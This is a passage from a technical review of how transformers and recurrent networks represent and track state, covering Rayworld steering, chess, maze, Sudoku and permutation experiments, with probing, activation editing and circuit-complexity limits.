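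The map does more than copy examples from its training data, though. Averaging the activations from the ten most similar training states gave an Edit Index of +0.33, compared with +0.59 for the map. Changing only the newest input frame also had much less effect than the map. Reaching a similar score (+0.63) required replacing the last three frames, which suggests that the model relies on several frames at once.

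To check whether the probes had found the wrong directions, they also measured how the average activations change with each coordinate and steered along those directions instead. The best Edit Index was −0.02, with a fidelity of 0.02.

Steering worked better when the target described how a disc looked than when it described where the disc was. On the model with eight rays, gradient steering scored −0.07 with exact coordinates. Dividing the area into evenly spaced bins raised the score to between +0.35 and +0.39, and grouping positions that light up the same rays raised it to +0.59. Much of the gain came from using categories instead of exact coordinates, but the rest suggests that the model represents a disc's appearance more directly than its position.

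Blink makes the discs' positions harder to observe, but it doesn't make them easier to steer. However, it is a limited test of memory because the benchmark excludes edits that don't change the observation, and therefore mostly excludes discs that remain hidden.

More informative observations didn't make steering work either. In one version, each frame gave the model the views of five observers standing around the area. An MLP probe recovered the state from the raw frames with a score of 0.98, but the two steering methods scored only +0.02 and −0.10. In another, the discs faded smoothly towards their edges, so even a tiny movement changed the frame. Training raised the linear probe's score from 0.62 to 0.96, but steering still failed.

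### Causal states when the future has inputs

Brodjian and colleagues explain these differences through causal states, the groups of histories that predict the same future. The definition has to change when something outside the system affects what happens next, such as a player's actions or an observer's choice of viewpoint. Barnett and Crutchfield (2014), in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*, give the version for systems with inputs. Two histories $h$ and $h'$ belong to the same causal state when

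$$P(o_{>t} \mid h, u_{>t}) = P(o_{>t} \mid h', u_{>t}) \quad \text{for every } u_{>t},$$

where $o_{>t}$ stands for the future observations and $u_{>t}$ for the future inputs. Barnett and Crutchfield condition on the future inputs because they want to describe how the system responds to them. Otherwise, the causal states would also depend on how likely each input was.

Allowing more future inputs can split causal states but never merge them, because two histories must then agree on more predictions to share a state. In the five-cell corridor, if the walker will take only one more step and it is always to the right, a model needs to distinguish only cell 5 from the rest. If that step may go either way, the model needs three groups, namely cell 1, cell 5 and the cells between them. If any sequence of steps may follow, the model must distinguish all five cells.

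The splitting goes no further than the belief state, because two histories that give the same probabilities for every possible current state also give the same predictions, whatever inputs follow. When the history fully determines the state, a model that had to prepare for enough different inputs would therefore need something close to the full state.

This explains why five fixed viewpoints don't necessarily make Rayworld more editable. They make the discs easier to locate, but the views the model must predict are fixed in advance, so it could predict each one without forming a description that would work for any other view.

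The argument is about which distinctions a model must keep, not how it represents them. It doesn't guarantee that a model will encode coordinates along directions that a probe can edit, so whether a model does this has to be tested experimentally.

### Changing the viewpoint at every frame

In the test, every frame comes from a different viewpoint. The input alternates between frames and viewpoints, so the model receives the next viewpoint only after it has processed the current frame. At each viewpoint token, the model predicts how the discs will look from there.

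One model's viewpoint token could attend only to the frame token immediately before it, so that frame token had to hold everything needed to draw the next frame from any viewpoint. Another model's viewpoint token could attend to the whole history. The researchers edited the discs' coordinates at the frame token in both models.

| Model | Pseudoinverse injection | Gradient steering |
|---|---|---|
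| 8 rays, fixed viewpoint | +0.21 (0.00) | −0.07 (0.12) |
| 8 rays, changing viewpoint, previous frame token only | +0.55 (0.41) | +0.42 (0.37) |
| 8 rays, changing viewpoint, whole history | −0.79 (0.00) | −0.61 (0.01) |
| 128 rays, fixed viewpoint | −0.02 (0.02) | −0.10 (0.03) |
| 128 rays, changing viewpoint, previous frame token only | +0.20 (0.14) | +0.14 (0.15) |

With eight rays, the changing viewpoint raised the score for pseudoinverse injection from +0.21 to +0.55 and fidelity from 0.00 to 0.41. With 128 rays, the gain was smaller. The inverse map also worked very well on the changing-viewpoint model (+0.84), but only when it wrote at several layers at once.

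The gain disappeared when the model could attend to all the earlier frames. Once the viewpoint is known, the model can work out that view from those frames, so it no longer needs a summary that suits every view.

The low score with full history doesn't prove that the frame token lacks the discs' positions, because the token might contain them even if the model relies on earlier frames. The successful model also differs from the fixed-viewpoint model in both its unknown viewpoint and its restricted attention. A model with a fixed viewpoint and restricted attention would show how much of the gain comes from the restriction alone, but the published comparison doesn't include one.

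### Limits of the edits

The main results come from one training run per version. Brodjian and colleagues retrained each main version twice more for a shorter time. Across the three runs, the standard deviation was at most 0.004 for Probe Skill and at most 0.034 for the Edit Index of successful methods. Some failures varied much more, such as the inverse map on adjacent-noflip (0.42). The published checks don't cover the changing-viewpoint models.

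Every model was a transformer with eight layers, so a recurrent network or a transformer of another depth might behave differently. But the difference between Othello and Rayworld doesn't seem to come from their input formats. When the researchers turned each possible eight-ray frame into a single token, so that Rayworld's input resembled Othello's list of moves, steering by coordinates still failed and the inverse map still succeeded.

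The scores also measure only the next prediction. At the following step, the transformer recomputes its activations from the original frames, and only the frame it has just predicted reflects the edit. In a test with 32 Rayworld cases, the Edit Index fell from +0.61 to −0.63 after one further step.

To make an edit last, the researchers also had to change the past frames. They calculated where the moved disc would have been in each one, wrote those positions into the model with the inverse map, and replaced the past frames with the model's predictions. The edit then persisted as the model generated later frames. This method relies on running Rayworld's simple motion backward exactly. Small errors in the rewritten frames could also accumulate over longer sequences.

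## Chess and mazes, with the position given or withheld

Othello-GPT receives only moves and the Rayworld models receive almost the whole scene, but they also model different worlds. Chess allows both conditions in the same world, because a training set can contain either the moves of a game or its positions. Mazes add a further case, in which the prompt describes the whole layout before the model takes its first step.

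### Moves and positions

The table shows the first three moves of a chess game in two notations, followed by the position they lead to. (A "move" here is one player's turn.)

| Notation | Text |
|---|---|
| UCI | e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 |
| PGN | 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 |
| FEN | rnbqkbnr/pppp1ppp/8/4p3/4P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKB1R b KQkq - 1 2 |

UCI notation gives the square a piece leaves and the square it reaches. After the move g1f3, a model can work out that f3 holds a knight only if it knows that a knight was on g1. PGN gives the type of piece (N for a knight, no letter for a pawn) but usually only the square it reaches, so each move reveals a little of the state. In both notations, as in Othello, the moves determine the position but never show all of it, which is the third training condition. A chessboard is easier to track than an Othello board because most chess moves change only two squares.

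FEN describes the board row by row, starting from black's side. Capital letters are white pieces, lower-case letters are black pieces, and numbers count empty squares. The next three fields show that black moves next, that both players may still castle on either side, and that no en passant capture (a special pawn capture) is available. The last two numbers count the moves since the last capture or pawn move, and the rounds of play.

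Even a FEN string doesn't quite give a complete observation of the state. A game can end in a draw when the same position occurs three times, but FEN doesn't record earlier positions, as Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. Two games can therefore reach the same FEN string when only one of them is a move away from such a draw. The list of moves shows far less of the state directly, but it does determine which positions have occurred before.

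### Tracking the board from moves alone

In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) trained 12-layer transformers on games in UCI notation. Each square was one token, so the researchers could test a model without a probe. They gave it the first 51 to 100 moves of a game and then the starting square of the next move, such as f1. If f1 held a bishop, the model had to output a square the bishop could legally reach.

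They also tested whether a little information about the state helped. Some models trained on games in which a letter for the type of piece being moved appeared before a random 15% or 25% of moves, and were tested on games without these letters. Other models received the letter before every move, in both training and testing. The table shows how often each model's top prediction was a legal move.

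| Training games | Moves only | Some piece letters, in training only | All piece letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 74.0% | 88.4% | 87.0% |
| 50,000 | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.7% |
| 200,000 | 97.7% | 97.0% | 98.2% |

When the model trained on 15,000 games, including occasional letters raised its accuracy by 14 points, even though the test had none. With 200,000 games, the letters no longer helped on this measure. Observing part of the state during training thus made tracking easier to learn, but the model could also learn it from enough moves alone.

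Occasional letters in the training games helped the model identify the piece it was moving, but not take account of the pieces in its way. In 1,000 test positions, the model trained on 15,000 games without letters made 168 predictions that didn't fit the type of piece on the starting square, such as moving a bishop like a knight. Adding occasional letters cut this to 20. It did not reduce the number of moves through or onto blocked squares, which was 48 without letters and 58 with them.

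The letters also allowed a more direct test. After a game without letters, the researchers could enter "N" and check whether the model named a square from which one of the player's knights could move. When the letter stood for the type of piece that the player moved next, accuracy rose from 91.3% with 15,000 training games to 100% with 200,000.

Toshniwal and colleagues then limited attention to the latest 50 tokens, or about 25 moves. Accuracy fell from 74.0% to 69.5% with the smallest training set and from 92.9% to 86.0% with the middle one. (For the largest set, the published scores match another model's in every column, which may be a copying error.) The model can still get some information from the opening, because each layer can pass it on from tokens that attended further back. So part of the drop may come from having to relay information that an unrestricted model can look up directly.

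An LSTM, a recurrent network, did even worse, with 60.2%, 73.8% and 93.4% on the three training sets. It had fewer than half as many parameters as the transformer, so recurrence may not be the only reason it did worse.

### A board and an estimate of the players

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, looked for a representation of the board inside transformers trained on chess games. The models had 8 and 16 layers and were trained on 16 million human games, written in PGN and fed in one character at a time. More than 99% of their moves were legal.

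Linear probes then classified each square as empty or as holding one of the six types of piece, owned by either the player about to move or the opponent. They classified 99.1% of squares correctly in the smaller model and 99.6% in the larger one, compared with about 75% in untrained copies. The study has no observation baseline, which would be useful because PGN names the pieces that move.

The Othello model trained on championship games had a much weaker representation of the board, and Karvonen suspected that it had too few games to learn from. His chess dataset was about 120 times as large, and his models represented the board even though the players chose their moves strategically.

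To test whether the models used this board, he chose a piece that the model was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece from the activations, leaving the text of the game unchanged. If the model used the edited board, its next moves should be legal on a real board without that piece.

| Model | Legal without the piece, no edit | Legal without the piece, after edit | Legal on the original board, after edit |
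|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | 41.0% | 90.4% | 81.8% |
| 16 layers | 40.5% | 92.0% | 85.4% |

The rise from about 41% to over 90% overstates the evidence for an edited board. Before the edit, most of the illegal moves were moves of the deleted piece, so an edit that only made the model less likely to move that piece would also raise the score. The last column gives better evidence, because in the larger model 92.0% of moves were legal without the piece but only 85.4% were legal with it. At least 6.6% of the moves must therefore have been legal only because the piece was gone, for example because another piece moved to its square, so the model had begun to treat the square as empty.

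In the 8-layer model, single-layer edits worked best at the fifth layer (85.5%) and much less well at the first (7.7%) or last (42.5%). Editing Othello boards also worked best in the middle layers.

In games between people, the players' skill is another hidden part of the state, and it affects their next moves. PGN moves don't include it, and a short stretch of play isn't enough to determine it with certainty, so it belongs to the fourth training condition. Karvonen trained probes to distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050. The probes were 90.5% accurate on the 16-layer model and 69.3% accurate on its untrained copy.

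He then took the model's average activations in games between strong players, subtracted its average activations in games between weak players, and added the difference to its activations as it played. In ordinary games against the chess program Stockfish at its weakest setting, this raised the larger model's score only from 69.6% to 72.3%, but in games that began with 20 random moves, it raised the score from 16.7% to 43.2%. The probe had classified 99.4% of such games as weak play. The unedited model therefore seems to have played badly partly because it was predicting what weak players would do.

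### Training a model to write out the position

In *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, Walker and Lyons (2026) gave networks only the moves of 10 million games, and the networks learned to output the complete FEN-style position after every move. This measures how well an architecture can track the board when training directly rewards it, but doesn't show whether the same network would learn to represent the board if it were trained only to predict moves.

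The table shows the share of positions that a transformer and three recent recurrent designs got right, for models with about 8 million and about 40 million parameters. A position counts as right only if all 75 of its labels are correct, including the 64 squares, the castling rights and the move counters. The random games are sequences of random legal moves, cut to the same lengths as the human games.

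| Architecture | Human games, 8M | Human games, 40M | Random games, 8M | Random games, 40M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 74.4% | 99.96% | 39.1% | 97.4% |
| SLiCE | 96.6% | 99.95% | 74.7% | 96.6% |
| Mamba-3 | 98.1% | 99.99% | 81.6% | 99.0% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 99.1% | 99.96% | 88.4% | 98.7% |

The smaller transformer, which has only two layers, does much worse than the recurrent networks. This is consistent with the theoretical limits on what transformers with so few layers can track. The larger transformer has six layers and nearly matches the recurrent networks, but it is also wider, so the improvement may not come from depth alone.

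Most of the remaining differences between the architectures don't show up on human games. At the larger size, all four are almost perfect on human games, but their error rates on random games range from 1% to 3.4%. Unfamiliar tokens can't explain the higher error rates, because every move in the random games also occurs in the training data. The models must have learned to rely partly on patterns typical of human play.

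Random games average about 328 moves at their original length, compared with 69 for human games. On these full-length random games, the larger Mamba-3 gets 81.1% of positions right, SLiCE 73.5%, the transformer 72.9% and Gated DeltaNet 61.2%. Gated DeltaNet comes last mainly because it makes errors in the move counters. It gets both counters right in only 65.9% of positions, but it gets all 64 squares right in 87.4%, compared with 81.3% for the transformer. A single score for the whole state can therefore hide which part a model gets wrong.

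### What a network adds to a position it receives

When the input contains the position, a network can use its layers to evaluate the position instead of reconstructing the board. Ruoss and colleagues trained transformers on separate positions in FEN, shuffled so that no game history remained. Given a position and a legal move, the network had to predict Stockfish's estimate of the player's chance of winning after that move. Stockfish makes its estimates by searching many possible continuations, but the network had to answer in a single pass.

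The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast online games against people. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, each of which required every move in the sequence to be right. Only 1.3% of the puzzle positions appeared in its training data, so it can't have memorized most of the answers. These scores show that the network computes something about the consequences of moves, but they don't show how, or whether it represents particular future moves.

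Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for such moves inside Leela Chess Zero, a strong open-source chess program. Leela normally combines a neural network with search, but they studied the network alone. The network is a 15-layer transformer that receives one position and treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so they could look for information about a move on the squares it involves.

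The test used 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solved and a weaker version did not. In one, white moves a knight to g6, black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and white then moves a rook to h4 for checkmate. Considering the rook move in advance helps in finding the knight move. If Leela looks ahead in this way, information stored on h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

To test this, the researchers made a small change to each position, such as adding or removing a piece. They chose changes that strongly affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then ran Leela on the original position and replaced the activations of one square at one layer with those from the changed position.

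At layer 10, replacing the activations on the third move's destination lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The reduction was only 0.55 for the most influential of the other squares in each puzzle, leaving out the first move's destination and the square that had been changed.

One attention head in layer 12 seems to carry this information back to the first move. In the example, it would let the square g6 attend to h4. When Jenner and colleagues set this one attention weight to zero, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Removing all 4,095 other weights in the head had a much smaller effect. A probe could also predict the third move with 92% accuracy in positions where Leela found a single best line of play.

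The future move follows from the position and the rules, so it adds no information about the state. But finding it takes computation, and the weaker network failed to solve the same puzzles from the same input. Leela had therefore computed something useful that wasn't explicit in its input.

However, Jenner and colleagues deliberately chose a favorable sample of puzzles, and they don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. In 83% of the puzzles, compared with 47% before the selection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in puzzles where the reply lands on a different square. The squares of the opponent's reply were also less important than those of the third move, and the researchers could not fully explain why.

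Other networks that receive the position represent threats. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a network, Maia-3, to predict human moves, again with one token per square. They broke its activations into 8,192 learned features and examined a sample. Many responded to forks, in which one piece attacks two others, or to pins, in which a piece can't move without exposing a more valuable one behind it. These features were most active on the squares involved. The researchers call this analysis preliminary, and they did not test whether changing the features would change Maia-3's predictions.

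Their experiments also show that a complete chess position can be an incomplete observation when the task is to predict a player's next move. Each of Maia-3's tokens represents one square and contains the pieces that stood on it in the current position and the previous seven. Predictions were substantially worse without the earlier positions, but including 31 earlier positions instead of seven brought no significant gain. Earlier positions have almost no effect on which moves are legal, but Monroe and colleagues suggest that recent moves reveal a player's plans.

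### Mazes described in the prompt

In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) gave a model each maze as a list of open connections in random order, such as "(1,2) <--> (1,3) ;", followed by a start and a target. The model then had to write the shortest path, cell by cell. The full state is in the input at every step, because the walls never move and the newest cell in the path shows the current location. But that information is spread across many tokens, and the list doesn't directly show which connections form a route.

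Two six-layer transformers, named Stan and Terry, solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes respectively. They differed mainly in how they encoded the order of tokens. Stan learned a separate vector for each position in the sequence, whereas Terry used rotary encoding, which builds the distance between tokens into attention.

In the first layer, three of Stan's eight attention heads and all four of Terry's gathered each connection at the semicolon that ended it. These heads attended to one or the other of the connection's two cells, which lie one and three tokens before the semicolon. In Stan, different heads covered alternate cells of the maze, like the two colors of a chessboard. After this layer, a semicolon's vector could hold the whole connection, which the input spreads over several tokens.

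To check what the vectors contained, Spies and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the activations after the first layer. A sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct each activation vector $h$ from a longer list of features $f$, of which only a few may be active at once:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d.$$

Here ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. A typical training loss is

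$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction and the second penalizes active features. The reasoning is that a network may represent more properties than its vectors have entries by giving the properties overlapping directions. If only a few properties are present at a time, the autoencoder can learn to separate them. Unlike a probe, it needs no labels, but researchers must then work out what each feature means.

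The maze models' vectors had 512 entries, and the autoencoders turned them into 2,048 features, of which about 21 were active at a time in Terry and 28 in Stan. Replacing the activations with their reconstructions did not change the models' behavior. Terry had a single feature for each connection, while Stan combined a feature specific to the connection with a general one for semicolons. The features matched the attention heads' output, and altering that output changed the features accordingly.

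They then edited the models' internal representation of the maze. They opened a connection by setting its feature to a high value at every semicolon, and closed one by setting its feature to zero. An edit succeeded if the model's path was valid in the altered maze. Opening connections generally worked better than closing them. In Stan, opening succeeded in 35% of cases and closing never did.

Stan's failures are weak evidence of how it represents closed connections. To test closing a connection, the researchers had to start from mazes with an extra one. These inputs were longer than any Stan had trained on, so it failed before they edited anything. Stan could sometimes use an extra connection when they added it through its features instead of the input, so the input's length was at least part of the problem.

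The evidence for a difference between opening and closing thus comes mainly from Terry. Spies and colleagues suggest that a model may rely more on signs that a connection exists than on signs that it doesn't. Lookup could also explain the difference. When the researchers close a connection at the semicolon, its two cells remain in the prompt, where later layers could read them again. When they open a connection, no token in the prompt contradicts it, because the list includes only open connections. Blocking later attention to the cells' original tokens would help test this explanation.

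The maze models therefore both read the layout and store it. The first layer reads the connections from nearby tokens and stores one at each semicolon. Later layers use these stored connections, since editing them changes the path. The experiments don't show that any single vector holds the whole maze. The models also don't have to update the layout, so the results can't show whether they would maintain a map that changed.

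Ivanitskiy and colleagues had earlier used linear probes to find the connections in mazes, but failed to control the model through those probes. Spies and colleagues think Stan's two-part code explains this failure, because moving the activations along a single probe direction would also disturb the general semicolon feature.

### Sudoku, where the model reorganizes the clues

Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, studied a prompt that also contains the full problem. It lists a Sudoku puzzle's clues, each as one token that gives a row, a column and a digit. An eight-layer transformer then fills in the remaining cells one at a time, and it completes 97.5% of puzzles correctly. The researchers trained linear probes on the token that ends the list of clues. These were the best results:

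| What the probe had to predict | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The digit in a cell | about 80% |
| The digits that could still go in a cell | 100% |
| Whether a row, column or box contains a digit | 100% |

The perfect scores alone are weak evidence, because a linear probe could get all three answers from knowing which tokens appear in the prompt. For example, a row contains a 5 exactly when the prompt includes one of nine possible tokens. The lower score is more surprising, because the prompt explicitly gives the digit in each clue cell, yet the probe recovers it less reliably than facts that depend on several cells.

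The network has grouped the clues by the rows, columns and boxes that determine which digits are allowed, so it has apparently not simply copied the grid. Similarly, the BabyAI model with complete observations kept most of the agent's surroundings at the action token but much less of the whole board.

Kniazev and Fijalkow also tested whether the network uses this grouping. When the network was about to place a digit, they edited its activations to indicate that the cell's row, column and box already contained that digit. Editing at layer 4 changed the top prediction in 99.7% of cases, and 73% of the new predictions were still valid moves on the original grid. The predictions changed even though every clue was still in the prompt, where later layers could read it.

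## Permutations, with each step written out or left implicit

Shuffling a row of objects involves almost no rules, whereas chess, mazes and Sudoku require a model to learn the rules as well as track the state. Each step is a permutation, or rearrangement, of the objects, and the model has to give their new order. Researchers can give the model only the steps, which is partial observation, or write out the order after every step, which is complete observation.

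### One shuffle in two versions

Five objects start in alphabetical order, and each step swaps the contents of two positions.

| Swap | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| 3 and 5 | C B E D A |
| 2 and 4 | C D E B A |
| 1 and 3 | E D C B A |

In the implicit version, the model receives only the swaps and must output "EDCBA". In the written version, the input already contains "CDEBA" before the last swap, so the model only has to exchange the first and third letters. Five objects have 120 orders and there are 10 possible swaps, so a table of 1,200 entries would cover every step of every written shuffle.

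The implicit version has no such table, because the number of possible sequences grows tenfold with each swap. Counting how often each swap occurs isn't enough either, because the order of the swaps affects the result. Making the first two swaps in the opposite order would give EBADC instead of CBEDA.

A model still doesn't have to apply the swaps one at a time. The first two together move the object in position 1 to position 5, the one in 5 to 3, and the one in 3 to 1. The last two exchange the objects in positions 2 and 4 and those in positions 1 and 3. A network can work out both combinations at the same time and then combine the results. Combining in pairs like this takes two rounds for four swaps and seven for 100. The intermediate results are instructions for rearranging any row of five objects, not orders of the objects themselves.

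### What a fixed number of layers can compute

At each token, a transformer performs a fixed number of successive calculations, however long the input is. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) describes the resulting limit in terms of circuits. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of constant depth and moderate size can solve, using gates that check whether enough of their inputs are on. NC¹ allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, transformers can solve only problems in TC⁰.

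Tracking permutations of five objects is one of the hardest problems in NC¹, in the sense that a TC⁰ solution to it would yield one for every other problem in NC¹. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no transformer of fixed depth can track five objects through shuffles of every length. Most researchers believe they differ, but *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) calls the question a fundamental open problem, and the newest theory, in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), still has to assume the answer.

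The limit doesn't rule out tracking shuffles of bounded length. Liu and colleagues, who found the two-layer shortcut for the corridor, proved that a transformer can follow any system with finitely many states if the transformer's depth grows with the logarithm of the sequence length. A fixed depth is enough for shuffles of four or fewer objects. For three objects, every permutation is either a rotation or a rotation combined with one fixed swap. A swap reverses the direction of the rotations that follow it. A network can therefore count the swaps before each rotation to find its direction, and then add up the rotations.

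Merrill and colleagues also expressed shuffles as chess moves. In a specially prepared position, a series of 12 moves exchanges two black pieces, so tracking a chessboard from UCI moves is in general as hard as tracking five shuffled objects. This result concerns the hardest games at unlimited length, so it doesn't conflict with the near-perfect scores Walker and Lyons reported for a six-layer transformer on human games.

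State-space models, which include S4 and Mamba, seem better suited to the task because they update a hidden state at every token:

$$h_i = A_i h_{i-1} + B_i x_i.$$

But S4 uses the same matrix $A$ at every step, and Mamba's matrices are diagonal. Diagonal matrices give the same product in any order, whereas the result of a shuffle depends on the order of its steps. Merrill and colleagues proved that models with a fixed number of such layers are subject to the same limit as transformers. An ordinary recurrent network is not, because it applies a nonlinear function at every update.

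The experiments used three tasks with 60 states each. In one, the states were the permutations of five objects that can be reached by an even number of swaps. One-layer recurrent networks handled all the lengths tested on this task, but transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences grew. Those three also needed more layers for longer sequences on a second task, even though constant-depth circuits can solve it. Theory therefore explains only some of the failures, and training may not find a solution even where one exists.

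### Two algorithms for unwritten steps

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied what transformers learn when their input contains only the permutations. They generated a million sequences of 100 permutations, for three objects and for five, and fine-tuned language models on them, mainly the 12-layer Pythia-160M. Unlike Othello-GPT, the model was trained directly on the state, because it had to output the current order of the objects after every permutation. It never received that order as input.

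The researchers worked out how four possible algorithms would look to a linear probe:

| Algorithm | How it finds the order | How well a probe finds the order |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Applies one permutation per layer | Improves by equal amounts per layer |
| Parallel | Combines all the permutations in a few layers | Becomes perfect at a fixed depth |
| Associative | Combines blocks that double in length at each layer | Roughly doubles per layer |
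| Parity-associative | Finds the parity first, then combines blocks | Roughly doubles per layer, but parity becomes readable early |

Parity is whether a permutation takes an even or odd number of swaps. Knowing it rules out half of the possible orders, and a network can compute it by counting the odd permutations.

All the trained models resembled one of the two associative algorithms. The researchers found no sign of the parallel algorithm, even with three objects, or of the sequential algorithm, which is the closest of the four to a running record. A 12-layer transformer could apply only about 12 permutations sequentially anyway.

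In every model, the probe's accuracy rose roughly exponentially with depth. In the parity-associative models, another probe could read the parity from early layers. With three objects, the state probe gave the correct order a probability of about one third at around the second layer, which is what the parity alone would allow.

Activation swapping supported the same conclusion. The researchers changed the first permutation in a sequence and ran the model on the result. At one layer, they restored the original activations for all tokens up to a chosen point and checked whether the original answer returned. In early layers, restoring a short stretch was enough. In deeper layers, the stretch had to be exponentially longer because the effect of the first permutation had already moved to later tokens.

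In the parity-associative models, some of these restorations recovered part of the answer but not its parity. When the original and changed sequences led to orders of the same parity, both kinds of model showed the doubling pattern. When the parities differed, the parity-associative models instead showed a sharp change at early layers, where they compute parity for the whole sequence.

In the associative algorithm, the vector at token $t$ after layer $l$ combines two shorter blocks:

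$$h_{t,l} = h_{t-2^{l-1},\,l-1}\; h_{t,l-1}.$$

In the five-object example, the last token would hold the combined effect of the last two swaps after one layer and of all four after two layers. By the last layers, every token's vector holds the current order, so a probe there would succeed almost perfectly. But the next token gets its order by combining shorter blocks of swaps, not by updating the previous token's order. Attention in one layer reads only what the layer below produced at earlier tokens, so the finished order comes too late for the next token to update it in the same layers.

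So the model reuses earlier calculations without keeping a running record of the state. Rofin and colleagues' Othello model also seems to reuse earlier calculations, and these could likewise be partial results rather than a complete board.

Li, Guo and Andreas caution that their tests can rule out an algorithm but can't prove that a model uses it exactly. For example, the attention patterns form the tree expected from the associative algorithm, but with redundant and crossing branches. Both kinds of model fail abruptly on sequences much longer than those in training. The associative models usually stay accurate for longer, while the parity-associative ones still get the parity right for some time after they begin to get the order wrong.

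Models trained on identical data can learn either algorithm for computing the state, sometimes depending only on the order of the examples. Pretrained Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm, while those trained from scratch tended to learn the parity-associative one. Training a model on parity first also pushed it toward the parity-associative algorithm.

### When the model writes each order

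When the model writes down the order, its output becomes input to its first layer. Each new token adds another full pass through the network, so the number of successive calculations grows with the length of the shuffle. Earlier theoretical work showed that a transformer can follow any system with finitely many states if it writes out one step per input.

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, trained transformers in this way on the same three 60-state tasks. The input lists all the permutations, and the model then writes the resulting states one by one. It learned all three tasks almost perfectly, including on sequences with a hundred times as many steps as the model had layers.

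The calculation is close to the table lookup in the five-object example. Attention brings the next permutation to the token for the latest written state, and the MLPs (the parts of each layer that process one token at a time) find the resulting state. Of the 3,600 combinations of permutation and previous state, 60 lead to each next state. The researchers matched 90% of the neurons in the last MLP to a particular next state.

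The criterion for matching a neuron to a state was lenient, since only 12 of the 60 combinations that activated the neuron most had to lead to that state, though chance would give about one. About 15.5% of the neurons matched perfectly. Combinations activated nearly the same neurons when they had the same result, and different neurons when they didn't. This is weaker evidence of a state representation than it seems, because any accurate model has to separate the 60 states by its last layer to output them.

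Putting false states in the text is a more informative test. Errors in older states made almost no difference, but accuracy fell to 1.7% when the latest state was false. The model apparently relied on the written state instead of recomputing it from the permutations, which were all still in the input. If it updated the false state correctly, it would always get the next state wrong, because two different orders stay different after the same permutation. But random guessing among 60 states would also score 1.7%, so the score doesn't show whether the model updated the false state or answered at random.

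Zhang and colleagues then trained a model on text containing such errors, and its accuracy rose to 89.6%. The model calculated the correct state at the token before the false one. When they blocked the last layer's attention to that token, a probe's accuracy on the correct next state fell from above 90% to nearly zero. The same block had little effect on a model trained without errors. So the model trained with errors learned to look up the written state when it was reliable and otherwise to retrieve its own earlier calculation.

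Another model was trained on sequences with some of the written states missing. A probe on its latest token could decode the next state and the two after it, with later states appearing in deeper layers. Suppressing the first of these states made the second almost impossible to decode. Over these short gaps, the model seems to work through the states one at a time in successive layers.

Writing out each state doesn't ensure that a model can handle sequences longer than those it was trained on. After training on up to 20 permutations, the transformer solved 99% of sequences of length 20, 24% of length 24 and none of length 30, while an LSTM solved every sequence at all three lengths. The transformer may have failed because it still has to find the right permutation in a longer list. Liu and colleagues avoided the problem on two simpler tasks by combining written steps with attention that favors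 recent tokens.

### Recurrent networks that keep a running record

In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) varied how often the input shows the state. They turned shuffles into Python sessions in which commands exchange the values of five variables and occasional print statements show part of the result. A pretrained transformer, Qwen3-0.6B, learned to track simple swaps when prints were frequent, but its accuracy fell as the prints became rarer. It never learned to track arbitrary permutations. Rarer prints also provide fewer training targets, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of seeing the state from that of practice at predicting it.

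DeltaNet, a recurrent design, succeeded with sparse prints and on longer sessions than those in training. At each token it multiplies its hidden state by

$$A = I - \beta k k^{\top},$$

where $k$ is a vector of length 1. Suppose the rows of the hidden state correspond to positions. If $k$ has entries $1/\sqrt{2}$ and $-1/\sqrt{2}$ for two of those positions and zeros elsewhere, setting $\beta = 2$ swaps the two rows exactly. Setting $\beta = 1$ replaces both rows with their average, which loses track of which object was where. A version of DeltaNet that limited $\beta$ to 1 failed to learn the task.

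In the successful network, one head consistently set $\beta$ close to 2. Restricting that head's range reduced accuracy, while restricting any other head in the same layer had no effect. Siems and colleagues conclude that this head tracks the state. They did not decode the order from the head's hidden state or replace one order with another, which would test more directly what the head stores.

Other recent designs get around the limits of S4 and Mamba. *Complex KDA* (2026) proves that one layer of its design can't track five objects but three layers can track any group of permutations. *Kalman Linear Attention* (2026) reports that one or two layers solve the 60-state version of the five-object task, using a nonlinear update that can still run in parallel.

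*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* compares such designs on StateBench, whose hardest problems combine swapping variables' values with assigning new ones. The researchers trained models with 275 million parameters on problems of 8 to 256 steps. The transformers did not fully learn the problems even at those lengths. Gated DeltaNet, with $\beta$ allowed to reach 2, learned them perfectly and remained accurate up to about ten times the training length before declining.

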